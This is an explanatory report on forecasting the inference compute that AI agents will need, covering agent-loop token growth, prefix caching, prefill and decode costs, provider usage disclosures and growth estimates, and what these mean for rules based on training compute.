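# Forecasting the inference compute that AI agents will need, and what it means for rules based on training compute

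## What inference compute is and why it is being forecast

Inference compute is the computing power it takes to run an AI model once it is built. A chatbot uses a little for every reply. An AI agent, a model that works on a task over many steps and operates other software, uses far more. By August 2026 agents dominated the inference traffic of commercial providers, as Quilici, Shan and Ibarra report in *AgentX* (2026). Companies are ordering chips and power supplies now for demand years ahead, and the size of that demand is very uncertain.

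A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is good. During inference, someone gives the model new text and gets an answer, and the weights normally stay the same. NVIDIA's *What Is AI Inference?* makes much the same distinction. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs continue for as long as anyone uses the model, so *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a marginal cost.

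Both kinds of work consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred trillion trillion operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips peaks at about 7 × 10^17 low-precision FLOP/s, according to the specifications in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI. At that speed, the rack would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

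Language models process and generate text in tokens, each a word or part of one, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. In his letter *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng estimates that a person reads about six tokens a second. He argues that generating tokens much faster than that is useful for agents, because an agent produces most of its tokens for its own later steps and can get through hundreds of thousands before a person sees anything.

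Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks a chatbot how to check a list of bank payments against a list of members. The question is a sentence or two and the answer about a page, so the exchange takes roughly a thousand tokens, and the model runs once. Google put the electricity for its median text prompt in 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Epoch AI estimates about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. All three figures are less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

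Now suppose the treasurer gives both files to an agent and asks, in one paragraph, for the finished accounts and a letter to everyone who has not paid. The agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the software opens it and adds the contents to the text so far. The model then runs again on all of that text and outputs its next request, perhaps a short program to compare the lists. If the program fails, the software adds the error message to the text and the model runs again. If the model runs 100 times in an hour on text that averages 100,000 tokens, it processes ten million tokens, ten thousand times as many as in the chat exchange.

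Real sessions reach those round numbers. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session made more than a hundred model runs, processed around ten million tokens and used, by his estimate, 0.6 kilowatt-hours (0.25 to 1.2). In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, software developer Couch (2026) reports that his median session with the same product used 24 requests, 592,000 tokens and about 0.041 kilowatt-hours. Both men describe themselves as unusually heavy users, so neither represents the general public, and their energy figures differ by a factor of fifteen. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, in which eight models each tried to repair 500 real software faults four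 times. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

### Demand, use, capacity and electricity

A headline about "AI demand" may refer to any of four quantities, and they do not grow at the same speed.

Demand at a given price is the number of tokens that people would buy at that price if nothing limited their purchases. It isn't measured directly, so Epoch AI estimated it from the reported token use of staff at Meta and the spending allowed to some engineers at Apple. It calculated how many tokens would be used if every software engineer in the world who used AI daily (about 47% of some 30 million) used it at those rates. The result was 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, a twentyfold range for a single profession. Most engineers are not allowed to spend as much as those at Apple.

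Actual use is the number of tokens that providers serve. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Actual use falls below demand whenever providers ration, as Anthropic has done by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours. The difference is called unserved demand.

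Capacity is the most that installed chips could deliver if they were fully busy. Epoch AI estimated how fast Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, could run on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request held 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each held 128,000, which is closer to a long agent session. FLOP/s is not a sufficient measure of capacity because memory and the links between chips also limit inference (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by his index, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

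The five billion tokens served per second can't be compared directly with the capacity of 500 million, because the first number includes input tokens and the second does not. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't show an overload. At eight input tokens for every output token, only about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second are output tokens.

The fourth quantity is electricity drawn, which is often the one specified in contracts. The chipmaker Cerebras has disclosed an inference agreement with OpenAI for 750 megawatts, which *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) cites as a sign of how much money is moving into inference. The number of tokens a megawatt can produce changes over time. The arithmetic that Nvidia's data-centre chips can do per unit of energy has risen about 150-fold since 2016, as Hausfather notes, and better software adds to that. A forecast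 in megawatts is therefore of little use for estimating tokens unless it specifies the year and type of chip.

### Who needs the forecast, and why utilities are the model

Chip buyers have the most money at stake. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The chips that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, and Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that whether customers will want that many is "the open question".

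Published figures for growth in token use differ widely. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) forecasts that token consumption will grow 24-fold by 2030, or about 2.2 times a year over four years. The token counts that Epoch AI collected had recently been growing about tenfold a year, a rate that would produce a 24-fold increase in about 17 months. Epoch AI was describing recent growth, not projecting it to 2030, but a company ordering chips has to judge how much of that growth will continue.

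Grid planners care about the electricity. Hausfather cites estimates that AI data centres will use around 12% of US electricity by 2030, and much of the planned capacity is due to have its own generators, mostly gas-fired. Governments also care where the chips are. Since 2022, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI investment supplied almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

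Electric utilities have faced this kind of problem for a century. A power station takes years to build and runs for decades, and because storing electricity in bulk has been expensive for most of that century, a utility has needed enough generating capacity for its busiest hour. Customers lose supply if it builds too little and pay for idle machinery if it builds too much. Owners of data centres and chip factories are in a similar position, though chips go out of date much faster than turbines.

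The electricity industry has also been badly wrong about computers before. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020, a claim that McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quotes from the energy analyst Amory Lovins. That did not happen. Forecasters in the industry have learned to manage such errors by estimating demand from the appliances that create it, planning for several futures at once, and comparing old forecasts with what happened. These long-range methods are worth borrowing to forecast inference compute. Very short-range methods are already being borrowed. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) trained a network on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud to predict a cluster's token load over the next half hour, much as a grid operator predicts the evening peak.

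Most of the vocabulary carries over.

| Electricity planning | Inference | What it tells the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Annual energy (kilowatt-hours per year) | Tokens per year | Total volume, and so fuel or running cost |
| Peak load (megawatts) | Peak tokens per second | How much capacity the busiest moment needs |
| Load factor (average load divided by peak load) | Chip utilisation | How much of the equipment stands idle |
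| Appliance saturation (share of homes with, say, air conditioning) | Share of workers who use agents | How far demand can still spread |
| Appliance efficiency (energy per unit of cooling) | Compute per token | What each unit of use costs in resources |

An average of five billion tokens per second is about 160 quadrillion a year. If the busiest hour ran at twice that average, the load factor would be 50% and providers would need enough chips to process 10 billion tokens per second. Utilisation compares average use with what the chips could deliver, so it equals the load factor only when peak demand uses all of the chips' capacity. If some chips are spare even at the peak, utilisation is lower.

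The comparison with electricity breaks down in two places. First, every kilowatt-hour is the same, but tokens differ enormously in cost. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens, $5 for new input and $0.50 for input already processed and stored. Couch used these prices to guess at the energy behind each type, though he warns that prices follow business strategy as well as cost. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were of the cheapest kind, and only 0.4% were output. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people on the model marketplace OpenRouter, but because of these differences between tokens, the totals are a poor guide to how much more compute the agents used. Second, the number of tokens per job is unsteady. Bai and colleagues saw runs on the same task differ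 by as much as thirtyfold, far more than a refrigerator's electricity use varies.

Inference compute is also hard to forecast because AI systems keep changing. A refrigerator stays in the kitchen for ten years or more, so a planner who knows this year's stock knows much of the next decade's. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. On one test of graduate-level science, a score that cost 30 cents a question in early 2025 cost four hundredths of a cent less than eighteen months later. Part of that fall may come from shrinking profit margins rather than saved compute, since sellers can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Using less compute per task also need not lower total compute.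 Hausfather points out that cheaper computing has so far gone together with more use of it, so a forecast that only extends the efficiency trend will probably be too low.

How much models are run also matters to lawmakers. Several laws and agreements place duties on AI developers when training a model took more than a set number of FLOP. The amount used in training stays the same whether the owner then runs ten copies of the model or ten million, and whether each copy works on a problem for a minute or a month. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers have moved part of their computing from training to inference, and a smaller model that uses inference compute well can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems, though not on every task. If some dangers grow with the amount of inference, do rules based only on training compute miss them, and is there a workable rule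 that would not?

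## How one agent task turns into compute

The treasurer's agent had to run on the whole text so far at every step, because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this text for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first prompt contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the tools the model may use, notes on the working folder and the user's request. Codex then adds each tool call, such as a command to open a file, and its result to the end of the text. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool.

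The text that the model reads on a given call is its context, and it grows with every call. Suppose the first call reads s tokens and each later call reads a tokens more than the one before, where a is the model's last output plus the tool's result. Call number k reads s + (k − 1)·a tokens, and n calls together read

n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2

If an agent session starts with 20,000 tokens of context and grows by 2,000 tokens per call, the model reads 3.45 million tokens over 50 calls. Reading the starting text 50 times accounts for 1 million of these, and the growth accounts for the other 2.45 million (2,000 × 1,225). Only 118,000 tokens are new, with 20,000 on the first call and 2,000 on each of the other 49. The remaining 97% are repeats from earlier calls. Doubling the session to 100 calls raises the total to 11.9 million, about 3.4 times as much, because the growth term rises roughly with the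 square of the number of calls.

The growth figure is realistic for coding. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers had run with Claude Code and Codex, and found that the context typically grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a call. Other workloads use fewer tokens. Patel and Li (2026), in *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads*, report that traces from the AI company Applied Compute start at around 10,000 tokens and average about 20 tool calls, each adding some 750 tokens. By the formula, the model reads about 340,000 tokens in such a session, a tenth of the total in the first example.

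An agent uses more tokens when it reads something early in a session than when it reads it late. If it opens a 10,000-token file on its fifth call out of 50, the 45 later calls each read the file again, which adds 450,000 tokens to the session. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for joining two stretches of work. If the earlier stretch adds g tokens to the context and the later one makes m calls, the later stretch reads an extra m·g tokens.

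The formula stops applying when a session's context nears the model's limit. The software then replaces the context with a short summary, a step called compaction, and growth starts again. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in 9.7% of sessions. An agent can also hand work to subagents, which are further copies of a model that start with a fresh context. Leaving out the calls that hand out the work and collect the results, five subagents making ten calls each would read 1.45 million tokens in total, compared with 3.45 million for a single agent making all 50 calls. However, the new tokens would rise from 118,000 to 190,000 because each subagent has to read its own starting text.

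### What caching saves

When a model reads a token, it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later text. Prefix caching stores these numbers so that the next call can reuse them. It works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. Bolin lists changes that break the match, such as switching models or changing the list of tools mid-session. An early version of Codex lost the cache just because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order.

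Without caching, the chips in the example would process all 3.45 million input tokens from scratch. With perfect caching, they would process 118,000, or 29 times fewer. The table shows the cost of both cases at the Claude Opus 4.5 rates given earlier, assuming 400 output tokens a call and excluding Anthropic's charge for writing to the cache.

| | Tokens | Price without caching | Price with caching |
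|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | $0.59 | $0.59 |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | $16.66 | $1.67 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 3,470,000 | $17.75 | $2.76 |

Cached tokens still cost something, and there are so many of them that they make up 60% of the cheaper bill. Zhu and colleagues got almost the same share when they priced their real sessions, with 59.5% for cached input, 29.2% for newly processed input and 11.2% for output. Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear in the length of the conversation instead of quadratic, but that is true only of the new tokens. A 100-call session with perfect caching would cost $7.93, nearly three times as much as the 50-call one.

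Caching also saves a lot of time. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a call with a context of 21,600 tokens takes about 2 seconds of input processing if the cache misses and 0.15 seconds if it hits, and the ratio grows as the session gets longer. Even a slower cache helps. Quilici and colleagues report a test in which a server reloaded the stored form of 32,000 tokens from its ordinary memory in 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds.

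In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. Most misses happened when the agent had to wait for a person, who often took longer to reply than the provider kept the cache. The chips processed 3.8 times as many tokens because of misses as they did for new text, so better storage could have raised the hit rate to about 99%. In the worked example, if the hit rate fell from 97% to 90%, the chips would have to process 345,000 tokens, three times the minimum.

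The 97% cache hit rate does not apply to all traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) covers two months of cache records from a production system, in which most requests reused either nearly all of their input or almost none of it. Long inputs were less likely to hit the cache than short ones because fewer of them continued an earlier exchange. A forecast therefore needs separate hit rates for agents in mid-session and for requests that start fresh.

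### Prefill and decode

Reading input and writing output put different demands on a chip. In prefill, the model processes all the uncached input tokens together and stores their keys and values. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. Epoch AI modelled both stages for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. For each stage, it calculated the time needed for the arithmetic and the time needed to move data in and out of the chips' memory, then used the longer of the two, since a chip can do both at once.

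Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, of which about 32 billion take part in processing any one token. Each of those requires a multiplication and an addition, which makes 64 billion FLOP per token. Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier text, requires a further

2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The attention FLOP per token depends on the sizes of a key (d_k) and a value (d_v), the numbers of attention heads and layers in the model, and the context length. Only the context length varies between requests. Attention FLOP per token rises in proportion to it, so attention FLOP for a whole prompt rises with its square.

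For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, processed in a batch of B requests at once, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Prefill is limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, and decode by how fast they can read memory. For every output token, the chips must read all 500 gigabytes of weights again, plus the stored context of each request. Providers run hundreds of requests together because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch.

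While decode waits for data, the chips can get on with the arithmetic of the next batch's prefill. A full cycle then takes whichever is longer, the total arithmetic (1.5 × B) or the total data movement (869 + 0.5 × B). The two are equal at 869 requests. Below that number, a larger batch gets more out of the rack. Above it, the arithmetic units are already full and extra requests only slow everyone down. (Epoch AI's article also gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 × B, which would put the crossover near 1,090.)

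Long contexts change this balance quickly. At 25,000 input tokens, the crossover comes at 130 requests. Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens multiplies the weight arithmetic in prefill by 16 and the attention arithmetic by 256. That is why the capacity estimate given earlier falls from 20 billion output tokens per second at 8,000 input tokens to 6 billion at 25,000 and 0.5 billion at 128,000.

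Those totals come from a model that Epoch AI calibrated against 111 runs. Before calibration, the model overestimated real benchmark results by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The calibration implied that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. It lowered the estimate for one rack at 8,000 tokens from more than 600,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

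A bigger problem in applying the figures to agents is that Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange with nothing in the cache. When an agent reuses 97% of its input, the chips skip most of the prefill arithmetic and memory becomes the main constraint. By Epoch AI's numbers, the stored context takes about 33 kilobytes per token, so the 118,000 tokens at the end of the worked example fill 3.9 gigabytes. The chips must read this data each time they run the model to produce more output. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of fast memory could hold about 3,300 such sessions. The figure of 0.5 billion is therefore probably too low for agents that reuse most of their input, and about right only for long requests that start with an empty cache.

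Agent sessions can fill a system's fast memory, as tests by Quilici and colleagues show. They ran the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 chip and on the older B200, which has a third less fast memory. With 384 agent sessions at once, the B300 system read 91% of its input from fast memory. With about half as many sessions, the B200 system read only 73% from fast memory and had to fetch nearly 20% from slower memory.

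### What recorded sessions look like

Those tests used AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, built from real sessions. Employees who agreed to take part sent their Claude Code and Codex traffic through a proxy that recorded the timing and size of every request. By August 2026, Quilici and colleagues had collected more than 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens. They published 393 Claude Code sessions, replacing the text with coded blocks of 64 tokens that show where one request repeats another without revealing what it contained. To test a chip, the benchmark fills the blocks with synthetic text and replays the sessions at their recorded pace for an hour.

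The median request in the published set has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The median pause between calls, mostly while a tool runs, is 3.84 seconds. Subagents appear in 44% of sessions. *CacheWise* (2026), which studied other Claude Code users, found that the ratio of input to output tokens was about 21 times as high as in chatbot traffic, before accounting for caching.

AgentX describes heavy use. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* reports that the published set includes only sessions with at least 20 requests. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data made about 16 model calls, so the same rule would have excluded roughly half of them. The AgentX sessions also came from the staff of one research firm, who are unlikely to be typical users. The input lengths are partly reconstructed because the recorder couldn't see everything that Anthropic's servers added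 to a prompt. These limitations matter little for testing chips, but a forecaster who multiplied 142,000 tokens by the number of agent requests in the world would greatly overestimate total token use.

Zhu and colleagues' data pose a different problem because a few very long sessions account for most of the spending. The median session in their trace cost $0.61 at list prices and the mean was $9.70, so multiplying the median by the number of sessions would understate the total about sixteenfold. Another limitation is that the people in the trace were researchers who build software and recorded their own work.

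### Predicting the tokens a task will take

Forecasting would be easier if agents could predict how many tokens a task needs. Bai and colleagues tested this by having agents inspect the code and estimate their token use before attempting each of 500 software repairs. The estimates correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best, where 1 would be perfect), and all eight models guessed too low. The estimates were worst for input tokens, staying low even when actual use ran into the millions. This could happen if an agent counted how much text it would read but not how many times it would read it, though the study did not test that explanation.

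Asking the models for estimates sometimes used a lot of compute too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the estimate as on the task, and two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Human experts were little better at predicting token use. They had rated each task by how long it would take a programmer, and 6.7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

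The thirtyfold difference between runs of the same task, mentioned earlier, is the extreme. Typically, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

Ouyang and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model on past runs. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six language models. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, where the median run used roughly 250,000 to 310,000 tokens, their forecast at the start of a task was off by 144,000 tokens on average, only slightly better than the agent's own estimate, which was off by 152,000. Across all the models and task types, the trained forecast was slightly worse at the start than the best alternative. It became much better when they updated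 it after each call during the run, with the average error falling to 80,000 tokens, against 126,000 for the agent's own updated estimates.

They also produced ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. At the start of a task, their ranges contained it in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the agents' own ranges. They achieved this with wide ranges, which spanned about 750,000 tokens on average. They switched off compaction and subagents for the experiment, so real sessions may be even harder to predict.

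Much of this variation matters less when forecasting a whole industry, because random differences between runs largely cancel out over millions of tasks, though slowly when a few long sessions dominate the total. Differences that affect every task in the same direction do not cancel out. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same repairs, so total demand could change if people switched models, even if they gave agents the same work.

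### Which unit to forecast

A single total for all types of token is a poor basis for forecasting compute, although *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the token as a unit of account and calls it the basic unit of the AI economy, as the kilowatt-hour was for the industrial age. The worked session has 3.47 million tokens whether it costs $2.76 or $17.75, and 3.47 million output tokens would cost $87.

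A forecast in chip-hours or megawatts goes out of date as hardware and software change, although chip-hours would match what a provider has to buy. Quilici and colleagues describe a repair to one piece of serving software for AMD chips that raised the cache hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45% on the same recorded sessions. The repair steeply reduced the chip time needed to meet the same user demand.

The most useful unit for demand is therefore tokens by type, counted per task: new input, cached input and output, together with the length of the context. A planner can turn these into chip time as a last step, for a stated model and chip:

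chip time = new input ÷ prefill speed + output ÷ decode speed at that context length

Cached input affects the calculation because it lengthens the context, which slows decode, and because it occupies memory even while the session waits for a tool. Short and long sessions should be calculated separately. Patel and Li found that a test repeating one average session overstated a system's throughput by 10 to 20% compared with the real mix, because a request twice as long takes more than twice as much compute.

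If only a total token count is available, a forecaster can split it into output, new input and cached input using measured ratios. In Zhu and colleagues' data, each output token came with about 12 newly processed input tokens and 281 cached ones. Those ratios describe programmers' usage, and token use varies by task. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 made a median of 20 or 21 calls to repair software and read or wrote about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens on each. To answer questions about long documents, it made five or six calls of more than 120,000 tokens each.

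## Measuring how much agents use today

No one measures inference across the whole industry, so forecasters have to piece together the figures that companies choose to publish. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) point to three obstacles: providers disclose selectively, some count only output tokens while others count all tokens, and use grows so fast that figures soon go out of date.

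Growth is also hard to calculate because older estimates are imprecise. The cross-provider estimate that Litowitz and colleagues cite for mid-2025 ranges from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. In May 2026, Epoch AI used a total from Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Based on these estimates, use grew between 4-fold and 44-fold.

### What providers disclose

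Google has published the longest series of monthly token counts. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) collects its totals for all products: 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later, 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. These totals include image and video processing and the AI summaries that appear above search results without users having to request them. They do not separate input from output, new text from cached text, or use by agents from use by people.

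Google's newest disclosure covers only its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, a little under half of the May total for all products. API traffic is a better guide to agent use than the overall total because agents built by other companies reach Google's models this way. But it also includes ordinary chatbots and bulk document processing, so it is not a count of agent use either.

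Matsuoka also cites outside trackers that put China's use near 180 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, up from about 30 trillion in mid-2025. Part of that is video, and a ten-second generated clip counts as 350,000 tokens, more than twice the input of the median agent request in the AgentX recordings.

These figures don't fit together well. China's February rate comes to about 16 quadrillion tokens a quarter and Google's May rate to nearly 10 quadrillion, which together fit within the all-provider total of 40 quadrillion. But if Chinese use had kept growing at the same pace until May, it would have reached about 32 quadrillion a quarter, and China and Google together would have exceeded the total even without OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Chinese growth may have slowed, or Exponential View may count tokens differently or cover an earlier quarter. The 40 quadrillion figure is therefore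 rough and could be off by a factor of two.

All of these sources miss the use of models that companies run on their own machines. Matsuoka argues that this use is growing as open models improve and firms try to keep their data private. When a business moves an agent from a cloud service to its own server, the provider's token count falls even if the agent does as much work as before.

### Agents and people on OpenRouter

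The model marketplace OpenRouter is the only one of these sources that splits tokens between agents and people. In October 2026, Downing reported 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people without giving the period, which is most likely a day. Matsuoka reports that OpenRouter handled more than 31 trillion tokens a week in late May, or 4.4 trillion a day. If the October figures covered a week, traffic would have fallen by more than 70% in four months, while daily figures would mean that it roughly doubled. The doubling is much easier to believe because volumes were still accelerating in late June.

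On that reading, agents accounted for 84% of OpenRouter's tokens, having overtaken people only around 1 February. Each agent request used about fifteen times as many tokens as a request from a person. If that ratio still held in October, OpenRouter handled about one agent request for every three from people.

However, OpenRouter's May traffic was only about 1% of the all-provider total, and its customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models. Its token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. In late May, Anthropic's models had about 11% of the tokens and 42% of the revenue, so they earned roughly six times as much per token as other companies' models did on average. It would be a mistake to apply OpenRouter's 84% to the whole world, since Google's total alone includes a great many search summaries.

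### What companies spend and earn

Spending gives more weight to expensive work than token counts do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year.

These totals include training and research as well as inference, so they are an uncertain guide to any one of them. Suppose a company's total spending grew fourfold in a year. Its inference spending would have grown sixfold if inference's share of the total rose from 40% to 60%, but less than threefold if that share fell from 60% to 40%. When memory is scarce, a company can also spend more on chips and data centres without getting proportionately more compute.

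Revenue leaves out training, but it also leaves out free use and a company's own use of its models. In October 2026, Stewart put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese companies had about $11 billion between them. China may account for 40% or more of the world's tokens, which is far more than its share of revenue, so most of its tokens must be cheap or free.

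### Use inside Meta and OpenAI

Some of the most detailed figures describe companies' own staff. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. That is about 24 million tokens per employee per day, and the total equaled almost half of OpenRouter's traffic in May. These figures include both input and output. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token, which gives around a million output tokens per employee per day. The ratio was nearly 300 to 1 in the programmers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, and using it instead would give about 80,000.

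OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The average must be far above the median. It would be $940 a day even if everyone in the top tenth used exactly $7,000, the next 40% used $600 and the rest used nothing.

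Until June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours in total than the research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most of its agent use. The dollar values are list prices, so they overstate what the compute costs OpenAI if its prices include a profit.

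Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, used breakpoint fits to estimate how fast this use was growing. A breakpoint fit allows the growth rate to change at a date that the data determine. In its simplest form, with use U at time t in months, it is

log₂ U(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Before the breakpoint τ, agent use doubles b times a month. After it, agent use doubles b + c times a month, so the current doubling time is 1/(b + c) months. A single line fitted to the whole year would average the slow and fast periods together.

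Willison (2026), a software developer, describes OpenAI's chart as showing daily use per median researcher near zero through February, then rising to about $150 by June and staying flat into July. It then climbed to about $600 by late August. Two doublings in five or six weeks is faster than one a month, but a one-time jump can look like rapid growth while it is under way. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

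Another measure, from before the summer jump, suggests that the jump alone does not explain the pace. According to the AI education company SmarterX, the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. That is a doubling every five or six weeks, though from a very low base. For the median employee in a legal role, monthly output grew 13-fold over the same period.

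Monthly doubling cannot last long, because it would multiply use by 4,096 in a year and take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million. Growth among the heaviest users already seems to have slowed a little. After OpenAI updated its figures in November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. If those people use at least as much as the top tenth did in August, heavy use grew at most 3.3-fold in two or three months, whereas monthly doubling would have multiplied it by four to eight.

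### Why growth estimates range from twofold to tenfold

Epoch AI found that token use had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Matsuoka estimates from public figures that it is growing four- to sevenfold a year, and that underlying demand is growing only two- to threefold. The estimates differ partly because they use different dates.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth at a yearly rate |
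|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion a month | 49× |
| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion a month | 6.7× |
| Google, all products | October 2025 to May 2026 | 1.3 to 3.2 quadrillion a month | 4.7× |
| Google, API only | Three months to October 2026 | Up 40% | 3.8× |
| Microsoft Foundry, which runs models for business customers | January to March 2026 | Up about 30% on the previous quarter | 2.9× |
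| OpenRouter | Spring 2025 to late May 2026 | 5 trillion to 31 trillion a week | 4–6× |
| OpenRouter | Late May to early October 2026 | 31 trillion to about 61 trillion a week, if the October figures are daily | 7× |
| China, all providers | Mid-2025 to February 2026 | 30 trillion to 180 trillion a day | 15× |

Google's growth has slowed sharply since its first year, so an average over a long period will exceed the current rate. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is higher than Google's 6.7-fold growth in the latest full year but lower than the Chinese rate, which could have raised the all-provider total. Epoch AI also warns that token counts don't show changes in model size, context length and price. People buy more tokens when prices fall, so some of the tenfold growth is a response to cheaper tokens.

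Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, gives five reasons for going lower than the published figures:

- **Tokens that providers add themselves.** Google decides how many search summaries to generate, so its total partly measures Google's product choices.
- **Customers changing routes.** When a company moves its work to OpenRouter from a direct contract with a model's developer, OpenRouter grows and total use does not.
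- **Subsidised prices.** Some use would disappear if customers had to pay the full cost, particularly in China's price war.
- **Repeated context.** Much of the extra use by agents is the rereading of old text, which Matsuoka expects companies to cut first.
- **Timing and selection.** Agents took off in February 2026, so growth rates from the middle of the year catch the steepest part of the curve. Companies also tend to publish token counts when the numbers are impressive.

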